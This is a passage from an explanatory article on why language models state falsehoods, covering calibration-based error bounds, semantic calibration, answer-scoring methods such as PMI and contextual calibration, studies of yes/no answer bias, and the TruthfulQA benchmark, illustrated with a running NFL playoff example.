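The singleton-rate bound fits references to books and articles less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, point out that most publications get several mentions, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. A lower bound sets only a minimum for errors, so these inventions don't contradict it, but they do mean that rarity explains only some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural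 network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

The clearest example of a poor model in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a counting error rather than a missing fact. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

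### Yes-or-no questions

The bounds so far are useless for the playoff question. If "Yes" is the only wrong answer about the Chiefs, |E| is 1, and the corrections are larger than anything they could be subtracted from. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with exactly one correct answer out of C choices and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve on the Is-It-Valid problem, with any threshold. With two choices, the factor in front of opt is 1, so err is at least opt. The bound has no δ term, so it also holds for badly calibrated models.

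The reason is clear with two choices, one true and one false. If we pick the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the rule accepts each answer with the same probability that the model gives it. So the rule accepts the false answer as often as the model would produce it, and rejects the true answer equally often. Averaged over thresholds, the rule's error rate is the same as the model's, so at least one threshold must do no worse than the model.

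A model that cannot tell the 32 NFL teams apart gives the same probabilities for every team. The best rule for such models accepts "No" and rejects "Yes" each time, which is wrong for the 14 teams that made the playoffs. So opt is 14/32, or 43.75%. No such model can have a lower error rate over the whole league, and one that always answers "No" has exactly that rate.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. This two-choice bound depends on opt, the lowest error rate a given type of model can achieve when telling valid answers from errors. For a modern network, opt would be very hard to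 calculate, so the bound is more useful for explaining why errors occur than for predicting how many there will be.

### What the proof assumes, and how a model can escape it

Assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger, because real text contains mistakes that a model can copy. The version with prompts also assumes that the training data consist of questions and valid replies, with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors where it doesn't hold. For arbitrary facts, they also assume that each answer can be written in only one way.

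The theorem also makes a more restrictive assumption, that an answer can be judged from the prompt and the answer alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobiles. "Did the team make the playoffs?" has the same problem. The theorem covers that question only if it names the team and the season, so errors caused by leaving either out are in addition to those the theorem predicts.

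Some systems can still avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never states one because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains to a general audience that language models can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a calibrated model from stating falsehoods. The arbitrary-facts theorem covers text in which some questions get that reply. A calibrated base model learns to give the reply about as often as it appears in the text, but the writers gave it because of gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the training data. When the model does answer, it still has to guess at the facts it lacks.

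Abstention has to depend on the model's own uncertainty. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to do this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. A model answered each question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. So the method removed about four wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training largely because of tests that give no credit for abstaining.

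### Testing the link with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier (2024) form of the theory. They first used a simple model that predicts each item in a list from the one before. They trained it on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As that share increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

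A perfectly calibrated model would have shown a rise at least twice as steep. But miscalibration also increased as one-off facts became more common, and the bound subtracts miscalibration, so the result is consistent with the theory. It supports the direction of the relationship more strongly than it supports the exact numbers, and Miao and Kearns do not try to fit precise coefficients.

They also trained four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-small, one of the four, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Calibration got worse, as the theory suggests. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

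The results were less encouraging for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to the models behind today's assistants. Repeating examples late in training increased their false statements, while repeating them early reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any of the four models. So overconfidence can reduce falsehoods, as in the second row of the table of birthday models, but not reliably. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often.

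Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination altogether by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In the 2024 framework, a calibrated model that is missing enough facts must innovate. They prove that any model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem if the model still innovates.

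Kalai and colleagues use a simple framework with no prompts, in which a statement counts as true if it can occur in the source of the training text. They also assume that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for which teams reached the playoffs, because a model that had stored the final standings could work out who qualified even if no page said so. The result is therefore strongest for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, and this is also where they get their clearest predictions.

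### Calibration over meanings

The probabilities above are for exact strings, but users care about what an answer means. In the first playoff example, "No, they finished fourth" had a tiny probability because "No" can continue in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by sampling a model's answer to the same question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouping the answers by meaning. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the correct answer.

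A model's confidence in an answer is the share of its completions that give that answer, in any wording. If 35 of 50 completions mean that the Chiefs missed the playoffs, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. A model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if its confidence in its most common answer matches its accuracy at every level. For example, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

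Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism for how a base model could get these shares right without being trained to. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer 70% confidence on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the model's average penalty. If that change is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. This is close to the argument for a small δ, but applied to groups of answers instead of strings above a threshold.

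Making a "Paris" answer less likely is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. It has to adjust the probabilities for the first token, before the wording is settled. So it needs some internal estimate of how often it will end up with each answer. This estimate only has to predict the model's own answers, so the model can make it without having the correct one.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the relevant kind would lower its penalty. They assume, but don't prove, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and earlier theory partly supports this assumption. They also show that the adjustments take little extra computation if the model can already predict its own answers, though this doesn't prove that training will find them.

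The experiments covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. There were four sets of questions:

- TriviaQA has trivia questions.
- SimpleQA has factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.
- GSM8K has school-level maths problems in words.
- OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly has competition-level maths problems.

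Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a full sentence, or write out its reasoning first. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they gave short answers or full sentences. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model gets far more questions wrong than a large one, but its answers to the same question also disagree more.

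### How post-training and reasoning change calibration

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops rewarding accurate probabilities. Rewarding the preferred answer encourages a model to give that answer every time, even if it is only 60% likely to be right.

The most direct evidence comes from three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on human-style preferences between responses was much worse. That further training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that imitation preserves calibration better than training towards preferred answers,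 whether or not that training uses reinforcement learning.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues also found poor calibration over meanings in three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when the models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions with no documents to consult (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026). The same models were already well calibrated when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Lamb and colleagues improved the results without documents by fitting a single temperature on a separate set of questions, which worked better than more elaborate corrections. So some of the information about uncertainty survives post-training, in a distorted form.

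Written reasoning can also break calibration. Base models that reasoned before answering the maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples because many lines of reasoning went wrong in different ways. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

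This fits the proposed mechanism, since a model that has to work out an answer can't easily predict it beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by training small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. Where an add-on predicted the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. But they used the reasoning prompts only on maths, so the experiments don't show whether reasoning has the same effect on a question like the one about the Chiefs. Reasoning can also change which facts a model recalls, apart from any effect on its confidence.

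### Three wrong answers in ten

Kalai and colleagues conclude that calibrated base models must produce falsehoods, and Nakkiran and colleagues find that base models are calibrated. These findings are compatible. If a calibrated model has 70% confidence in its most common answer to each of 1,000 questions, about 300 of those answers will be wrong, and if fewer were wrong, the model would be underconfident.

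A single sampled answer is wrong more often than the model's most common answer. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and a well-calibrated model gives one 70% and the other 30%. Over many such questions, a sampled answer is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time and wrong 42% of the time. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues concerns the error rate of sampled answers like these, while Nakkiran and colleagues score only the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer lowers the error rate from 42% to 30%. No decoding rule can go lower using these probabilities alone, unless it sometimes abstains.

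Birthdays are an extreme case. A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each day of the year a probability of 1/365. That is well calibrated, but the date it produced would almost always be wrong. Each completion would still state a definite date, so the uncertainty would show only as disagreement between completions, which a user who asks once can't see.

Calibration also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A model that gave 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone pick out the errors. In the Chiefs example, ten straight playoff appearances gave "Yes" a probability of about 92% for the following season. If that figure is calibrated, about one team in twelve with such a run will miss the playoffs the next season, as the Chiefs did in 2025.

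Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. A model that gave "Yes" a 70% probability for every team would be calibrated on the fans' questions in the earlier example, but overconfident across the whole league. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a similar failure on questions about common misconceptions, because their theory applies only when the test questions resemble the training text.

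## Experiments on choosing between fixed answers

Nakkiran and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, whereas tests with fixed answers usually compare the probabilities of exact strings, with one wording for each answer. A model can then get a question wrong because people usually word the right answer differently, or because it gives a word such as "No" a high probability in that layout whatever the question. Researchers have tried to correct for both problems, mostly by comparing an answer's probability with its probability without the question.

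### Other wordings of the right answer

Suppose a multiple-choice question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Anyone who reads the list will pick "whirlpool bath". But a base model that doesn't have the list in its prompt spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub" is a far more common answer than "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then be the likeliest of the four options, even if the model gives much more probability to baths of all kinds than to puddles.

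Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce the effect named in their title, *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is one wording of an answer. The probabilities of all possible completions add to one, so any probability that goes to "bathtub" can't go to "whirlpool bath".

They also give a factual example, in which GPT-3 is asked which nation in North America has the most people. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test lists "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", it gives "Canada" the higher probability. The model's parameters are the same in both tests, so its wrong answer in the second is not evidence that it lacks the fact.

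### Three ways to score an answer

In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is an answer with n tokens, and d is a short text that leads up to an answer without asking the question.

Raw probability:

P(y | x)

Length-normalised score:

[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] / n

Domain-conditional PMI:

log [P(y | x) / P(y | d)]

An answer's raw probability shrinks with every extra token. Length normalisation uses the average log-probability per token, so a long answer isn't ranked lower merely because it is long. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely the answer is after the full question than after d. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:" as d. A rare wording is unlikely after both, so its rarity largely cancels out.

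Suppose "whirlpool bath" has three tokens and a probability of 0.002 after the question, while "puddle" has two tokens and a probability of 0.006. After d alone, suppose their probabilities are 1 in a million and 20 in a million (all these numbers are invented). The three scores then give:

| Score | "Whirlpool bath" | "Puddle" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.002 | 0.006 | "Puddle" |
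| Length-normalised | −2.07 | −2.56 | "Whirlpool bath" |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 7.6 | 5.7 | "Whirlpool bath" |

Holtzman and colleagues tested these scores on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without changing the models. For the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), PMI was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% of the tests. The table shows the model's percent accuracy on five of these tests. The "question left out" column gives the accuracy from choosing the answer with the highest probability after d alone.

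| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI | Question left out | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 | 20 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, harder) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 | about 25 |
| ARC-Easy (school science, easier) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 | 25 |

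The last two columns explain much of where PMI helps. An answer's prior is the probability the model gives it in a particular layout before receiving the question. On OpenBookQA, the prior tends to favor wrong answers, since choosing by the prior alone scores much worse than guessing. Dividing it out raises accuracy by about 25 points. On ARC-Easy, the prior tends to favor the right answer, and dividing it out lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

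Holtzman and colleagues attribute the ARC-Easy result to how the dataset's creators chose the questions. ARC-Easy contains questions that a search system or a count of co-occurring words could solve, and many of its right answers are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing. On HellaSwag, another language model wrote the wrong endings, and many of them sound odd even out of context. How natural an ending sounds by itself therefore helps identify the right one, but PMI discards this information.

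Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions to test whether competition between wordings causes the low raw scores. One item in COPA, a test of cause and effect, offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, the model receives "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator scores "the bar closed" after each. The scored string is now the same for both options, so its other wordings can't favour either one. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" cut the answer's probability roughly fifty-fold in the original order but made almost no difference in the reversed order.

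Results on the whole test are less clear. Raw scoring improved in the reversed order at four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same at one and got worse at three. For the largest GPT-3, the raw score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI scored 89.2% in the original order. If competition is the main cause of the low raw scores, as Holtzman and colleagues conclude, removing it should have helped more often, though some of the reversed sentences may read less naturally.

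### When competition can change the choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers. The rest of the probability belongs to other strings, and in the worst case every one of those strings is another wording of the runner-up. So competition can't have changed the choice if:

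1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(runner-up)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for other answers. Even if all of the 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the choice.

The bare playoff question fails this test badly, because the earlier invented probabilities of 0.03 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "No" differ by only 0.01, with 0.95 left over. Failing the test shows only that competition could have changed the answer.

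An evaluator can pass the test by putting the options in the prompt with a solved example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models with OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. For the largest GPT-3 base model on MMLU, the inequality held for 88% of questions when the prompt included one solved example and a lettered list of options, but for under 3% when it included one solved example and no list.

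If competition had been the main problem, accuracy should have risen as well. It rose for two heavily post-trained models, FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but hardly changed for the largest GPT-3 base model. The smaller base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the listed answers had the least probability, perhaps because a bare question is closest to the text they were trained to continue.

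In a further experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the options without the question. The options' total probability on MMLU rose from 0% to 67% on average, with little gain in accuracy. Adding the question then raised accuracy much more than it raised the total. The two measures can change by different amounts because models use the options mostly to identify which strings are acceptable, and need the question to identify which of them is right.

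PMI improved accuracy whenever the prompt left the options out, and it usually lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and lettered options without PMI for post-trained ones. They also point out that an answer like "No", which is right for many questions, has a high probability after d, so the division penalizes it on all of those questions.

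### Preferences for particular words

A few-shot prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No" puts nearly all of the probability on those two words, so other wordings have little left to take. The model can still favour one of the two regardless of the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described three such preferences in GPT-3:

- It favours answers that are common among the solved examples.
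- It favours answers that come near the end of the prompt.
- It favours words that are common in its training text.

The order of the examples could greatly change the result. A small GPT-3 model's accuracy at labelling film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% when the same four labelled examples appeared in different orders. When three positive examples came before a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

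These preferences affect recalled facts too. Zhao and colleagues gave the same model four completed statements followed by an unfinished one, such as "Obama was born in". In 50.2% of cases it repeated one of the four example answers, though that was correct only 24.7% of the time. It repeated the last example's answer more often than the first's. It also often gave "America" when the right answer was a less common name.

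Zhao and colleagues proposed *contextual calibration* as a correction. They replace the question with a string that should carry no information, such as "N/A", and keep the rest of the prompt. They then divide each answer's probability with the real question by its probability with "N/A" to get a corrected score. In one prompt for classifying reviews, which included two examples, GPT-3 labelled "N/A" positive with a probability of 61.8%. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" (an invented figure), the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the label switches to "Negative".

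This method is close to PMI, except that the solved examples stay in the prompt for both measurements, so the division can also remove preferences that the examples cause. Across a range of tasks, the method raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. "Calibration" here means adjusting the scores so that an empty input favors no answer, not matching a model's confidence to its accuracy as in the comparison with weather forecasts.

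The weak point is that the empty input may not be neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the results of GPT-J, an open base model. A longer string of "N/A"s made GPT-J more biased, but a string of random words of the same length didn't. The researchers suggested using random words from the test's subject matter.

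Even random words can fail as placeholders when a question has two parts to compare. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, they match exactly, which pushes the model towards saying that they belong together. The paper's method, batch calibration, uses real test questions instead. It averages each answer's score over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the answer's score on each one. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it treats any overall lean towards an answer as bias, even if that answer is correct for most of the batch.

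### Leaning towards "No"

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured these preferences in 12 open models from the Falcon, Gemma and Llama families, half of them base models and half post-trained. The correct answer is "Yes" for half the questions in their yes/no sets and "No" for the other half, so an unbiased model should answer "Yes" about half the time. All 12 models leaned moderately towards "No". The last solved example in the few-shot prompts had the answer "Yes", so a preference for repeating the most recent answer would have pushed the models towards "Yes".

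Larger models and post-trained models generally leaned less toward one answer. The worst case in Bhatt and Ivanova's tables is the Llama-3.1-8B base model on bAbI, a set of short reading exercises such as "Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" About 91% of its answers were the same word, presumably "No", and 59.0% of its answers were correct.

RBCorr, their correction, works much like batch calibration but uses about 100 questions with known answers, half "Yes" and half "No". It computes the average log-probability of each word over those questions and subtracts it from that word's log-probability on every other question. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the three corrections on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for the post-trained version of the same model without correction.

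| Test | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading) | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| ARITH (sums) | 74.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 78.8 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 79.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| EWoK (everyday situations) | 65.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| MMLU, social science (lettered options) | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 72.6 |

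On bAbI, RBCorr raised accuracy by 28.9 points, to slightly above the post-trained model's score. The base model's probabilities already separated most of the right answers from the wrong ones, but they were nearly all shifted towards the same word.

bAbI puts the necessary facts in the prompt, so it tests reading and simple inference. COMPS is the closest of these sets to a test of stored facts, with questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. There RBCorr gained 8 points and again brought the base model level with the post-trained one. These are general facts, though, and a single result such as the Chiefs' 2025 season may have left a much weaker trace in the model.

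The corrections rarely carry over to a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova took the averages from one prompt format, model or test and applied them to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. The success rate was 10.42% between prompt formats, the same between models, and 21.93% between tests. An evaluator who changes the prompt therefore has to measure the preference again.

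The lean towards "No" is not universal either. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on what follows from words such as "probably" and "must". Fifteen models leaned towards "Yes" and 14 towards "No". These questions test reasoning and supply all the facts needed, so the results are weak evidence about recall.

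Hasan and colleagues also propose a measure that exposes this sort of bias, which they call the competence floor. It is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "No" is correct. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 54.8% overall, but its floor was 9.5% because it nearly always answered "Yes". Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. Always answering "No" about the NFL teams is right 56.25% of the time but has a floor of zero.

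### When the model lacks the fact

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing the lean towards "No" on recalled facts. They asked four post-trained models the same questions in two formats. The model answers "Yes" or "No" in one format, and chooses between two written-out options with the same meanings in the other. A model that really judges a statement false should reject it in both formats.

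For each format, they take the accuracy on questions whose answer is "No" and subtract the accuracy on those whose answer is "Yes". Their negative bias score is half the difference between the two results:

score = ½ × (gap in the yes/no format − gap in the two-option format)

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 90% of the "No" questions and 60% of the "Yes" questions in the yes/no format, and 80% and 70% in the other format. The gap is 0.30 in the yes/no format and 0.10 in the other, so the score is 0.10. In a first experiment on questions that need several facts, the gap was always larger in the yes/no format.

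They then sorted questions by what each model appeared to have stored. They asked the model for an answer without giving it any documents, in a format that avoids "Yes" and "No" and allows it to abstain. The questions fell into three groups, depending on whether the model had the right information, wrong information or too little to answer. The lean towards "No" was strongest when the model had too little information.

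Sensible guessing doesn't explain why the word "No" makes a difference. If someone pairs a film and a director at random, the director probably didn't make the film, so "No" may be a sensible guess for a model that lacks the fact. But the same reasoning would equally favor the negative option in the two-option format.

Letting the models answer "I don't know", or giving them a relevant passage, generally reduced the lean. Having them reason step by step tended to increase it. The lean could plausibly affect the playoff question too, since a model with only a weak memory of the Chiefs' season is close to having too little information to answer.

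### Asking the opposite question

An evaluator can also detect a preference for a word by asking the same question in opposite terms. If a model answers "No" both to "Did the Chiefs make the playoffs?" and to "Did the Chiefs miss the playoffs?", at least one of the answers is wrong, and the evaluator can see this without looking up the result.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared such wordings to test whether language models, like people in surveys, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The study put 37,975 question variations to five post-trained models. The questions concerned legal texts supplied in the prompt, so they test reading and classification. Braun first asked each question as a choice between two options, such as "valid" and "void", then as a yes/no question about the first option, and also asked whether the model agreed or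 disagreed with that option.

In English, models gave 31% to 203% more answers against the first option when asked a plain yes/no question than when given two named options. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The answers to "Do you disagree?" are harder to interpret. When the question named both options, GPT-4o picked the first 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. If it kept to those judgements, it should have answered "No" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed with the first option, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase because 1,476 is more than 1,265. That comparison makes sense if GPT-4o read "disagree" as "agree". If it read the question correctly, it moved towards "Yes", which means rejecting the first option. Llama-3.3-70B answered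 "No" 269 times, far fewer than either of its earlier counts, which fits a move towards rejection better than a preference for the word "no".

When the answer to a yes/no question changes from "yes" to "no", the word, the verdict it expresses and its place in the list of options all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate these three factors, with 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. Half of the questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and half asked whether it opposed it. In each half, the instructions listed "yes" first in some trials and "no" first in others. Changing the order reverses a bias towards a place in the list but not a bias towards a word.

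Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.91 towards "no" when "yes" was listed first, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. Huang attributes 0.70 of this to the word itself and 0.21 to its being last in the list. When "no" was listed first, the position effect favoured "yes" instead, which reduced the bias towards "no" to 0.49.

That still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. Sonnet 4.5 then had almost no preference for affirming. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased in the yes/no format, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming. Perhaps a bias towards the word "no" had cancelled this out in the yes/no format. Luna would have ranked among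 the least biased models on a test that only compares opposite yes/no questions.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) extended the comparison to six languages and eight models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5. With plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", every model leaned towards "no" in every language, though the size of the lean varied a good deal. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, had leaned towards "yes" more than any other model in Huang's earlier experiment. The two experiments used different stories and instructions, so the reversal is another sign that these leanings depend on the prompt.

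The first word of a reply was a less reliable guide to its meaning when the question was negative. Asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", a model might open with "No" and then say that it was wrong. Huang and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the opening word and had another model interpret the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% for plain ones. The full sentences still agreed closely with the judgements the models gave when they could answer freely. An evaluator who asks "Didn't the Chiefs make the playoffs?" and records only the first word could therefore mark a correct reply as wrong.

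Both studies got better results when the model wrote out its answer. In Huang's experiment, two separate judge models agreed on 99.3% of the written decisions. The same approach could work for factual questions, although extracting an answer from written text introduces its own errors. Moral dilemmas have no recorded right answer, so neither study could measure how often the fixed-answer format makes a model answer incorrectly when it has stored the relevant fact.

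### Taking the prior out of the playoff answer

In the Chiefs example, a weak memory of the 2025 season lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.56 to 0.515, which left the false answer ahead. Dividing each answer's probability by its prior gives:

"Yes": 0.515 / 0.56 = 0.92

"No": 0.485 / 0.44 = 1.10

The corrected choice is "No", which is true. The second figure is 1.2 times the first, exactly the ratio by which the memory favoured "No". In this idealised case, the division recovers what the model has stored about the Chiefs and removes everything else.

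A real evaluator doesn't know that the prior is 0.56 and has to estimate it with a substitute question, such as "Did the N/A make the playoffs in the 2025 season?" Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50 on that question. The scores become 1.03 for "Yes" and 0.97 for "No", so the false answer, "Yes", wins again. When the model's memory of the fact is this weak, the result can depend on whether the evaluator used "N/A" or a random word.

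Dividing by the prior can cause errors even when the prior is estimated perfectly, because the prior also contains real information. One team in 32 wins the Super Bowl, the NFL's championship game, so a good prior for "Did this team win the Super Bowl?" is about 3% "Yes". If a well-informed model gives a strong team a 10% chance of having won, dividing by the prior gives "Yes" a score of 0.10/0.031 = 3.2 and "No" a score of 0.90/0.969 = 0.93. The method therefore picks "Yes", which is wrong nine times out of ten. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell under PMI for much the same reason.

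The loss is smaller for the playoffs because the league's rate is closer to 50%. If the model has stored nothing about a team, both scores are 1, so they don't favor either answer, although "No" is the better guess.

An evaluator who knows the real rate can replace the rate from the text with it. For the Chiefs, this gives "Yes" 39.3%, the same as the earlier calculation that started from the league's rate. For most factual questions, nobody has a table of real rates.

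Asking the question in two opposite wordings avoids some of this. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 when asked whether the Chiefs made the playoffs, and 0.45 when asked whether they missed them (invented figures). It would answer "No" to both. The first answer puts the chance that they qualified at 0.30 and the second puts it at 0.55. The average is 0.425, which favours the correct answer, that they missed the playoffs. Averaging cancels a preference for the word "No", because that preference counts once for each side. It also keeps whatever the model has stored about how often teams qualify, because that information supports the same verdict in both questions. The cancellation is only approximate, because writers use "miss the playoffs" and "make the playoffs" in different kinds of article, which also affects the model's probabilities.

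## Questions that people often answer wrongly

Correcting for a model's preference for "No" can help when the model has stored the right answer but that preference keeps it from being the likeliest answer, but the correction is unreliable when much of the training text is wrong. For example, many pages repeat the false claim that a goldfish remembers things for only three seconds, and a model that predicts those pages well will give "three seconds" a high probability.

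*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on questions that people often answer wrongly. The models in the original study are now several generations old, but researchers still use the questions.

### How the test works

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly over several random samples, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions without testing them on GPT-3.

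An answer counts as true only if it is literally true about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, and a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. They graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

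One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of the answers were true. The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, scored 58%. The gap was much wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 87% for the person and 21% for the model.

### Errors that better prediction makes more likely

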